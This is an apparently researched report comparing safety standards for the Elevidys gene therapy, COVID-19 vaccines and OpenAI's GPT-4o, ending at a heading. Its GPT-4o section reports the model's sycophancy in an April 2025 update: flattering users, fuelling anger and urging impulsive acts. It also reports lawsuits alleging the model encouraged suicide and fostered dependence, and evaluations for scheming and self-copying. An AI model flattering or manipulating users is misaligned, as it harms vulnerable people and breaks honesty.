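An early placebo-controlled trial of Elevidys missed its main goal, but among boys aged four and five, those given the drug appeared to do better than those given the placebo. Citeline's *Sarepta's Elevidys* reports that three FDA review teams recommended rejection. They considered this subgroup analysis insufficient and doubted that micro-dystrophin, the shortened protein that the treatment causes muscle to make, predicted a benefit. Its presence shows that the gene has reached the muscle, but it might protect muscle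 less well than the natural protein.

According to the trade publication BioPharma Dive, Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre that regulates gene therapies, pushed for a meeting of outside advisers after learning that staff were leaning towards rejecting Elevidys. The advisers voted eight to six in favour. In June 2023 Marks overruled the reviewers and granted accelerated approval for boys of four and five who could still walk, based on micro-dystrophin levels 12 weeks after treatment.

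The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, was already nearing its end. It compared Elevidys with a placebo in about 120 boys for a year, using a 34-point scale of movements such as standing, walking and jumping. In October 2023 Sarepta announced that the trial had missed its main goal. Boys on Elevidys had gained 2.6 points and those on the placebo 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sarepta's shares fell sharply (Carey, 2023, *Sarepta sinks as Elevidys misses DMD endpoint in confirmatory trial*).

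Other measures looked better. An FDA memo lists gains in how quickly the boys got up from the floor, ran ten metres and climbed four steps. Levels of creatine kinase, which leaks into the blood from damaged muscle, also fell much further than on the placebo. Researchers name a trial's main measure in advance because a trial with many measures will often produce a favourable one by luck. In EMBARK, however, several measures favoured the drug, and each difference would have been unlikely by chance alone. It was harder to tell whether such small gains would matter to the boys.

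The FDA's reviewers saw no convincing benefit and wanted to reject the application. In June 2024 Marks overruled them again, citing the totality of the evidence (Citeline's *Déjà Vu*). He granted traditional approval for patients aged four or over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not, a group that EMBARK had not included.

#### The deaths in 2025

In March 2025 Sarepta reported that a boy had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and a second death followed in June. Neither boy could walk. Doses are proportional to weight, so older and heavier boys get much more of the virus, which may have added to the danger. A third patient, a 51-year-old man, died after receiving an experimental Sarepta gene therapy for a different muscular dystrophy.

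On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, and the company refused. The agency was concerned because all three patients had received the same type of virus. Sarepta had already stopped supplying patients who could not walk. According to the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *ELEVIDYS Update* (2025), the company answered that it had seen no new danger in patients who could walk, and that the man had received a different product at a different dose. Its argument had some merit, since neither of the boys who died after Elevidys could walk. But Sarepta also had hundreds of millions of dollars in sales at stake, and it could legally decline the FDA's request.

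Three days later Sarepta gave in and suspended US shipments. According to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*, the company mentioned the need for a good working relationship with the FDA, which was about to decide on the drug's new safety label. The pause lasted about a week. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reports that investigators concluded the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment, and that the FDA recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk.

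In November 2025 the FDA added a boxed warning about liver failure to the Elevidys label and removed patients who cannot walk from the approved use. It told Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year to measure the risk to the liver. Sarepta had sold the drug for patients who cannot walk, the higher-risk group, for about a year before it stopped.

#### The position in late 2026

Elevidys remains on sale for patients who can walk, but sales fell to $83.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sarepta Therapeutics (2026), from $384 million in the last quarter of 2024. At the list price, $83.5 million would pay for treating about 26 patients. The company is testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can protect the liver. If the results from about 25 patients are good, it hopes to offer Elevidys again to patients who can't walk, about half of all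 people with the disease.

Sarepta also reports that, after three years of follow-up in EMBARK, treated boys' ability to rise from the floor had declined 73 per cent more slowly than that of similar boys outside the trial. BioSpace's *Sarepta's DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* quotes a neurologist who sees the same benefit in her own patients. The three-year result is encouraging but is weaker evidence than a placebo comparison, which was no longer possible because the boys on placebo had received Elevidys after the first year. Boys in a trial may differ from those outside it in the care they get or in how hard they try during tests.

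Sarepta has sold its three older Duchenne drugs for years without confirmation that they work. The FDA granted accelerated approval to Exondys 51 in 2016, although its advisers had voted against the drug and its reviewers had recommended rejection. Vyondys 53 followed in 2019 and Amondys 45 in 2021. In November 2025, the confirmatory trial of Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45 found no significant improvement in movement compared with a placebo. Sarepta has nevertheless applied for traditional approval of both, relying partly on records of patients who already take them, and the FDA is due to decide by 28 February 2027 (BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*). By mid-2026, Sarepta had not applied for traditional approval of Exondys 51. The three drugs together earned $240.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as Elevidys.

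Competition may affect those sales before the confirmatory trials do. Dyne Therapeutics expects a decision by 21 January 2027 on a drug for the same patients as Exondys 51. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *Sarepta's new CEO confident in clinical execution as DMD competitors close in* think Dyne's drug could take most of the market.

### How often the trials are late, and what they find

The health department's inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and found that Aduhelm's was generally an outlier, according to Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program*. The inspector general had concerns about only two others, one of them for a Duchenne drug from Sarepta.

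Late trials are more common. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, which the inspector general published in 2022, covers all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug centre granted from 1992 to 2021:

| Status in 2022 | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Confirmatory trials complete | 139 |
| Trials incomplete, not yet late | 69 |
| Trials incomplete and late | 35 |
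| Withdrawn | 35 |

The 35 late trials were a third of those still incomplete and an eighth of all the approvals, though news reports often said simply that a third of the trials were late. The count leaves out trials that finished after their original date, so the share that were ever late must be higher. Completed trials took four years on average, and four of the late ones were between five and nearly 12 years behind schedule. Between 2018 and 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with late trials. Some of those drugs may work well, so the money was not necessarily all wasted.

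Companies don't always delay confirmatory trials on purpose. According to BioPharma Dive, the main causes of delay include changes in a drug's ownership and changes in standard treatment, which can make a trial's original comparison obsolete.

Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff, writing in *JAMA* in 2024, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that the drugs helped patients live longer or better in 20 of the 46 uses (43 per cent). Yet the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to traditional approval. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were unresolved.

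The FDA converted some approvals that had not shown such a benefit because it also accepts other evidence, often a longer time before the cancer grows. In many cancers this measure is itself a surrogate, although some patients value the extra time before their disease worsens. Longer survival can also be hard to show because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer advances. The other 26 uses therefore include some in which the drug may well help and some in which it doesn't.

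### The 2022 law

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The agency decides when to impose this requirement. The law also makes companies report on the progress of their trials every six months and gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

Starting the confirmatory trial early changes the company's incentive, because it can't begin selling until it has set up the trial and, if the FDA insists, enrolled many of the patients. It also avoids the trouble Makena's maker had recruiting patients who could already get the drug. FDA cancer officials had recommended an early start before the law passed (CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*). In their figures, cancer uses that failed to show a benefit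 took about half as long to leave the market when a confirmatory trial was already running at approval as when one wasn't. Part of that difference may be due to the companies, since those that start trials early may be better organised or more confident in their drugs.

The FDA has since used its new powers. In February 2024 it completed its first withdrawal under the faster procedure, removing approval for the multiple myeloma drug Pepaxto. Patients taking Pepaxto in its confirmatory trial had died sooner than those on an older treatment. The FDA took about seven months from formal proposal to final decision, compared with two and a half years for Makena. In March 2024 it declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab, and the company said the only obstacle was low enrollment in the drug's confirmatory trials.

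These cases don't yet show that trials finish sooner overall. A study in *JAMA Health Forum*, which RAPS reported on, called for monitoring whether the law reduces delays or the FDA needs still more authority. Many of the trials companies have begun since 2022 aren't due for several years.

The law also does little to stop a regulator from approving a drug after its trial has failed. Sarepta would easily have met the new requirement, because EMBARK had enrolled all its patients before the FDA first approved Elevidys, and its results came out four months later. Eight months after the trial missed its main goal, Marks extended the approval to older boys and to those who could not walk.

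## COVID-19 vaccines in 2020: political pressure and a joint pledge

In 2020, three years before he overruled his reviewers on Elevidys, Peter Marks helped defend a safety standard for COVID-19 vaccines against the White House. By early September the disease had killed nearly 200,000 people in the United States, several companies were racing to produce a vaccine, and President Trump wanted one before the election on 3 November. Nine companies publicly promised not to seek authorisation until a large trial had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective, and all of them kept the promise.

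### How the companies saved time

New vaccines have usually taken more than ten years to develop (*SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*), but the first COVID-19 vaccines took less than one. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* explains that research on related viruses had already pointed to the spike protein on the virus's surface as a target. Companies could therefore begin designing vaccines as soon as Chinese scientists shared the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine 63 days after its design was finished (*The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*).

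Companies normally finish one stage of vaccine development before paying for the next, because the later stages are expensive and a vaccine may fail. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which took on much of this financial risk. The Government Accountability Office's audit for Congress, *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), puts the government's commitments at about $13 billion by the end of 2020.

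With that backing, companies began making doses on a large scale while their trials were running. If a vaccine had failed, its maker would have thrown the doses away. Early manufacturing therefore saved months without reducing the safety evidence.

Advance purchases didn't reduce the evidence a vaccine needed either. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* reports that the government agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses once it had a working vaccine, and that the government's orders from all the companies totaled $29.2 billion. Under a contract like Pfizer's, a company earned nothing from a vaccine that failed.

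Overlapping the tests carried more risk. GAO found that companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time. Some did certain animal studies during human trials, or relied on data from other vaccines made with the same technology. Volunteers could then receive a vaccine before researchers had finished a test that might have revealed a danger. But every company collected safety and antibody results from a small group before starting its large trial. The overlap exposed volunteers to some extra risk but did little to reduce the evidence available to the public. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* notes that companies submitted more data on effectiveness than is typical for a new vaccine.

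The pandemic also shortened the trials. Researchers can tell how well a vaccine works only after enough participants have caught the disease, and in late 2020 infections were so common that this took months rather than years. Roll Call reported that Pfizer enlarged its planned trial from 30,000 people to 44,000. A bigger trial produces cases sooner. Neither the high infection rate nor the larger trial shortened the time needed for delayed side effects to appear.

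### Why the FDA asked for two months

The FDA generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up before licensing a vaccine. In a public health emergency it can instead issue an emergency use authorisation, which allows the use of an unlicensed product if there is no adequate approved alternative and the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. In the summer of 2020 the agency told vaccine makers that authorisation would require a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, meaning that at least half the vaccinated people in the large trial had been followed for that long.

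Krause and Gruber (2020), who both worked in the FDA's vaccine office, explained the reasons for the two-month wait in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They wrote that reactions plausibly caused by a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months would leave time to observe and assess the late ones. The wait would also show whether protection was already fading, since the body's first antibodies peak within about a month. They acknowledged that some of the technologies had never been used in a licensed vaccine, which was an argument for waiting longer. But they considered two months justified, given long experience with other vaccines and the urgency of the pandemic.

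The two-month rule was already a compromise in favour of speed. The World Health Organization had proposed three months of follow-up on effectiveness. When the FDA's outside advisers met on 22 October, some worried that two months was too short, according to FDA slides (FDA, 2020).

The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) set other conditions. A vaccine had to reduce cases by at least 50 per cent, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30 per cent. The FDA also wanted about five or more severe cases in the placebo group, so that reviewers could check whether the vaccine made the disease worse. The document was advice rather than law, but the agency could refuse any vaccine that fell short.

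The follow-up rule made a vaccine before the election practically impossible. Pfizer's trial began in late July, with three weeks between the two doses. To meet the rule by election day, 3 November, half the participants would have needed their first dose by 13 August, about two and a half weeks into the trial. The FDA would then have had to review the results.

### The White House and the guidance

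Trump said publicly that a vaccine might arrive before "a special date". Stephen Hahn, then the FDA's commissioner, later told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, had privately asked him to "try to shrink this as much as possible". Democrats led the subcommittee (PBS NewsHour, *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment*, 2022), and its 2022 report uses strongly partisan language. But much of the report's account rests on messages written at the time and on the testimony of Hahn, whom Trump had appointed.

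The public had reason to doubt that the FDA would resist political pressure. In August, the day before the Republican convention opened, the agency authorised blood plasma from recovered patients as a treatment. Hahn greatly overstated the benefit at a press conference and then apologised. A week later, according to Dyer's *BMJ* news report *Covid-19*, he said the FDA might authorise a vaccine before full phase 3 results were available.

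In September the FDA sent its draft guidance to the health department and the White House for approval. Officials at both questioned the two months of follow-up. According to press accounts cited by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, Meadows called Hahn on 23 September to say that the White House would not approve the guidance because it would delay a vaccine. That evening Trump called the guidance "a political move". Hahn refused to change it, partly because he expected reporters to find out and public confidence to fall further. On 29 September Marks, whose FDA centre regulated vaccines, complained to Hahn that the uncertainty was doing more harm than a decision either way would.

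The FDA then published the standard another way, in the briefing document it posts before its outside advisers meet. On 6 October it posted *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), with an appendix summarising the advice it had already given companies, including the two-month rule. Hahn told the White House that the document was coming but did not ask for permission.

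According to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020), Meadows called later that day to say the White House had approved the formal guidance, and the FDA issued it within hours of the briefing document. Two unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had blocked the guidance and it had simply gone through review (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2020). The timing makes this hard to believe, and Trump called the guidance "another political hit job" the same day.

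Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November, six days after the election, and Trump accused the company and the FDA of holding back good news. Pfizer had planned to look at the data earlier, after 32 cases of COVID-19, but dropped that plan. An earlier announcement could have changed the news before the vote, but it would not have made the vaccine available sooner, because Pfizer didn't have two months of safety data until later in November.

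Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December, while the FDA was still reviewing it. On 11 December Trump publicly demanded that Hahn release the vaccine at once. Press reports said that Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the FDA didn't authorise it by the end of the day. The FDA authorised it that day, but it had decided to do so the night before, and Pfizer had already met the two-month standard. The threat probably brought the authorisation forward by a day at most.

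### What the nine companies promised

On 8 September, before the FDA had published its standard, the chief executives of nine companies signed a joint statement. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. They promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a vaccine had been shown to be safe and effective in a phase 3 trial that met the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge* gives the full text.

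Rivals can usually gain by breaking such a pledge, but these companies all depended on public trust. In a poll shortly before the pledge, 78 per cent of Americans worried that politics rather than science was driving the approval of vaccines. A person frightened by one company's vaccine might refuse them all, so a careful company could lose sales because of a careless rival. In an interview quoted by Michigan Public (2020), Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, linked the pledge to public concern about the process. Fear of lawsuits was a weaker motive than usual, because a federal declaration in March 2020 had protected the companies from almost all claims over COVID-19 vaccines.

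Most of the companies also gave up little by signing. Only three of their vaccines had begun phase 3 trials in the United States, so the other companies could not have applied to the FDA before the election, and they benefited if the companies that were ahead waited. Those ahead promised little beyond what the FDA was already asking of them.

The pledge was unenforceable, with no penalty and nobody to monitor it, and it set no minimum length of follow-up. It relied on regulators' requirements, so if the White House had forced the FDA to lower its standard, the companies could have applied on weaker evidence without breaking the pledge. Dyer pointed out that it also didn't commit them to publishing their trial data or prevent them from applying before their trials were due to end. Pfizer and Moderna both applied before then, as the FDA's guidance allowed.

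### Sputnik V

Russia's health ministry registered the vaccine Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, a few weeks before the start of its large trial, which was planned for about 40,000 people. The Gamaleya institute, a state research centre in Moscow, had tested it on 76 people, without a placebo group. Even if none of them had suffered a particular serious reaction, the true rate could have been as high as one in 25.

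In interim results from about 20,000 participants, published in *The Lancet* in February 2021, Sputnik V reduced cases by 91.6 per cent. Outside researchers found inconsistencies in the figures and asked for the underlying data, which the developers did not release. If the results are right, the vaccine worked about as well as Pfizer's, but officials could not have known that when they registered it.

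Sputnik V was the first COVID-19 vaccine to be registered, but 62 per cent of Russians polled by the Levada Centre in early 2021 said they did not want it. Neither the European Union's drug regulator nor the World Health Organization ever authorised it. The early registration may have contributed to both outcomes, but many Russians already distrusted their government, and international inspectors had found problems at a factory that made the vaccine.

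### Side effects too rare for the trials

The three vaccines that the FDA authorised in the first months all had much larger trials behind them:

| Vaccine | People in main trial | Reduction in cases | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | about 44,000 | 95% | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | about 30,000 | 94% | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | about 44,000 | 67% (moderate to severe) | 27 February 2021 |

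AstraZeneca's vaccine received British authorisation on 30 December 2020 but never reached the US market.

Even these trials were too small to detect the rarest harms. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial, so a side effect that none of them suffered could still affect one person in 7,000. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, later turned out to affect about one in 9,000 boys aged 16 and 17 after their second Pfizer dose, and was much rarer in most other groups.

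Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in roughly three people per million doses, and nine people in the United States had died from them by the spring of 2022. One man in the company's trial had suffered such a clot, but one case was not enough to show that the vaccine caused it. AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar technology, caused the same kind of clot more often.

Six months of follow-up would hardly have helped, because these reactions usually began within about three weeks of a dose. Researchers would have had to vaccinate about a million people for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one of the Johnson & Johnson clots. Monitoring after authorisation revealed the problem. In April 2021, six weeks after the first public doses, US authorities paused the vaccine because six women, out of nearly seven million people vaccinated, had developed clots. Waiting would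 also have meant more deaths from COVID-19, which killed about 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021.

### Why the pledge held

The companies kept their promise mainly because none of them could have gained by breaking it. The FDA controlled access to the US market and held every company to the same published standard. AI developers have no such assurance when they discuss joint limits. The FDA had also said that its outside advisers would discuss any application in an open meeting, so rivals and reporters would have seen at once if a company had applied too early.

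Drug regulators normally have that power, but other conditions were exceptional. The government had ordered doses from several companies, and global demand far exceeded what they could all make, so a company lost little by coming second. Moderna received its authorisation a week after Pfizer and still sold $17.7 billion worth of vaccine in 2021. The companies also had to wait only a few months, because infections were so common that the trials produced clear results by November, whereas a heart trial of Vioxx would have taken Merck years.

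The FDA's rule would probably have prevented an early launch even without the pledge, but the pledge may have discouraged the White House from going around the agency. US law gives the health secretary the power to issue emergency authorisations, which the secretary delegates to the FDA. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that he was troubled that others could reverse the agency's scientific decisions. To authorise a vaccine early over the FDA's objections, the secretary would in practice have needed a company willing to supply its trial data, and all the leading US contenders had just promised not to apply early.

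## GPT-4o: one week of safety tests in 2024, a withdrawn update in 2025

No regulator set a standard for OpenAI's model GPT-4o before its release in May 2024. OpenAI was one of more than a dozen companies that had promised the White House they would test new models for safety, but it chose the tests and judged the results itself. Some of its staff later said they had to rush. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to the model because it flattered users, and families have since sued over deaths that they blame on GPT-4o.

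### The launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google showed new versions of its Gemini models at its annual developer conference. OpenAI had also lost first place in Epoch AI's index a few months earlier, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had led for a year. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the new model matched its predecessor on English text and computer code, cost developers half as much, and answered speech in about a third of a second.

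In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and that some safety staff felt pressure to speed through a new set of tests to meet it, according to three people familiar with the matter. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers finished in a single week despite complaints from employees.

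Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company would allow more time in future. A member of the team responsible for the tests, who also spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete them but this was not the best way to work.

He had realised in April that time would be short, and had agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. The team then rehearsed for several weeks and arranged for evaluators in different cities to start as soon as the final model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

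Both sides agree that the safety tests took one week but disagree about whether that was enough. The rehearsals support OpenAI's view, because a prepared team can do much more in a week than an unprepared one. The fallback plan also made it easier for OpenAI to act on a bad result, since it could do so without cancelling the launch. But the plan kept the launch date fixed whatever the tests showed. The team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders on test results, that the group would have little time to study them.

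Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the long-term risks of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was criticizing the company's priorities in general rather than these tests. On 22 July, members of the U.S. Senate wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking how the company was meeting its public commitments on safety.

### What the tests covered

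The hurried week covered only part of GPT-4o's safety testing. OpenAI's safety framework required it to measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, change people's opinions, or act on its own to copy itself and gather resources. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that scored above "medium" in any category after safeguards were added. GPT-4o scored low in three categories and just reached medium in persuasion. It solved 19 per cent of high-school-level problems from hacking competitions and 1 per cent of professional-level ones, with ten attempts at each problem. OpenAI says it ran such tests throughout the model's development, so the week was probably the final round.

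Outside red-teaming took much longer, from early March to late June 2024. It began about ten weeks before the launch and ended about six weeks after it. OpenAI counted more than 70 outside experts in a safety update and more than 100 by August.

Red-teaming continued past the launch date, but the staged release made this less of a concern. The red-teamers concentrated on speech, and in May OpenAI released only the parts of the model that handled text and images. It began opening the new voice mode to a small group of paying users at the end of July, after all four months of red-teaming.

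Two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, tested the text version only after it was public. METR set it 86 tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4 in its ability to work independently. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, by which it meant deceiving its overseers to pursue a goal of the model's own. Both results were reassuring, but a bad one would have come too late to protect the first users.

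The system card appeared on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. Until then outsiders had only brief summaries of the results.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI keeps changing its models after release, and it made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. An update rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model markedly more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

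The fault came from training. Developers refine a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this score and several other changes had each looked useful alone but together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

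Before the release, OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | Nothing that blocked release |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly off |
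| Trial with a small number of users | Approval clicks, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The expert testers didn't name it either, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The update had good scores, but a few experienced people felt uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the experts (Willison (2025)).

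By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's explanations.

OpenAI promised to change how it approves releases. It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its expert testers. Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, would be grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and user trials looked good. The company would give some versions to volunteers first, and it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders have no regular way to check whether OpenAI does these things.

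Companies rarely publish an account like this. Most of what the public knows about Merck's decisions on Vioxx came out through lawsuits and congressional investigations, whereas OpenAI explained within a week how a measure of customer approval had outweighed its experts' doubts. But this is OpenAI's own account, written after users had complained, and it mentions no rival, deadline or sales target. It is good evidence that a commercial measure prevailed over a doubt about the model's behaviour, but not that competition hurried the decision.

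It also shows how customers can push a company toward less caution. The users in OpenAI's trial liked the fault itself, whereas patients get no pleasure from a drug's harm to the heart. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers.

### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI and Altman over his suicide. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* reports that he began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and died seven months later. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant and acted as a "suicide coach". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they claim wrongful death, negligence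 and strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

Seven more suits followed in November. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the deaths of five people aged 16 to 48 among these eight cases, though it warns that the list comes from the plaintiffs' motion. That motion, published with the judge's order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and that the product's flattery, human-like manner and memory for personal details fostered dependence.

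The complaints allege that Altman learned Google would present Gemini on 14 May, ordered GPT-4o's launch for the day before, and so cut months of planned safety testing to one week, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. The *Washington Post*'s report supports the one-week figure and says that OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, but it doesn't link that date to Google's event or say that anyone had planned months of tests. The complaints also repeat the word "squeezed", which OpenAI's tester had used to the *Post*, so they are not independent evidence on this point.

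OpenAI denies responsibility. It called Adam Raine's death a tragedy, but said he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. In its answer to the court, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that in separate suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that ChatGPT is not a product. If courts accept that argument, plaintiffs would have to prove their cases on grounds other than strict product liability.

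The litigation is still at an early stage. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated 12 cases in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge took over. By July there were about two dozen cases, Microsoft was also a defendant, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still learning whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

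OpenAI also faces two sets of federal cases. In April 2026 a judge refused to halt a suit against the company over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths*, 2026). The judge was ruling on the suit's overlap with a state case and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. In late November OpenAI again asked a court to dismiss the Florida State University suits (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

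State governments have sued too. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). A state that sues over misleading marketing generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing for the families to show.

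### Whether another month of tests would have helped

If the families' allegations are right, GPT-4o's worst fault appeared in long, intimate conversations, in which it agreed with people in despair and drew them away from other people. The tests that OpenAI fitted into one week didn't measure this. Another month of testing would have produced more careful scores for hacking, weapons, political persuasion and independent action. METR's later results don't suggest that the hurried scores for independent action were wrong, and the deaths in these lawsuits have nothing to do with hacking, weapons or political persuasion.

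The red-teamers came closer to the problem, since their subjects included self-harm and the tendency to treat the model as a person. They also had another six weeks after the launch, mostly to test speech. During early testing, OpenAI noticed people talking to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One told it, "This is our last day together." In the system card, OpenAI calls these cases apparently benign and says it intends to study emotional reliance further. Testers had therefore seen an early sign of the problem, but OpenAI had no test to determine how much attachment was too much.

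Some of the alleged harm also took far longer than a month to develop. Adam Raine used ChatGPT for seven months, and Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old Canadian whose mother sued in June 2026, confided in it for about 18 months. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Testers could have simulated such conversations in hours by having one model play a troubled user, but they would have had to add a new test instead of running more of the existing ones.

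More time might have done more good in April 2025, because expert testers already felt that something was wrong and might have worked out what it was with a few more weeks. A longer user trial would probably have helped less, because users who liked being flattered would have kept clicking to approve the responses.

A user trial can also miss a rare harm, as the vaccine trials did. Suppose, with invented figures, that an update seriously harms one user in a million each week. Among 500 million users, that is 500 people a week. A four-week trial with 100,000 users would have about a one in three chance of including anyone harmed.

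The withdrawn update can explain little of the harm alleged in these two cases. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update was released. Carrier died on 2 July, about two months after OpenAI withdrew it, and her mother's complaint counts expressions of suicidal thoughts starting in January 2024, before GPT-4o was released. The plaintiffs claim more broadly that GPT-4o was too agreeable throughout, which the withdrawal of one update neither proves nor disproves.

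OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy without delaying either release by a month. Researchers at Anthropic had published tests for it in 2022 and 2023, and a developer can run such tests in a day or so. OpenAI says that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was not a primary focus at the time. That may fully explain why it didn't test for sycophancy, although a company with a fixed launch date also has less reason to look for faults that its existing tests don't cover.

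## How long outside testers get with new AI models

METR and Apollo Research tested the text version of GPT-4o only after its public release. Outside evaluators have since tested many new models before release, typically for a few days to three weeks, and the developer decides how long they get.

### The record since 2023

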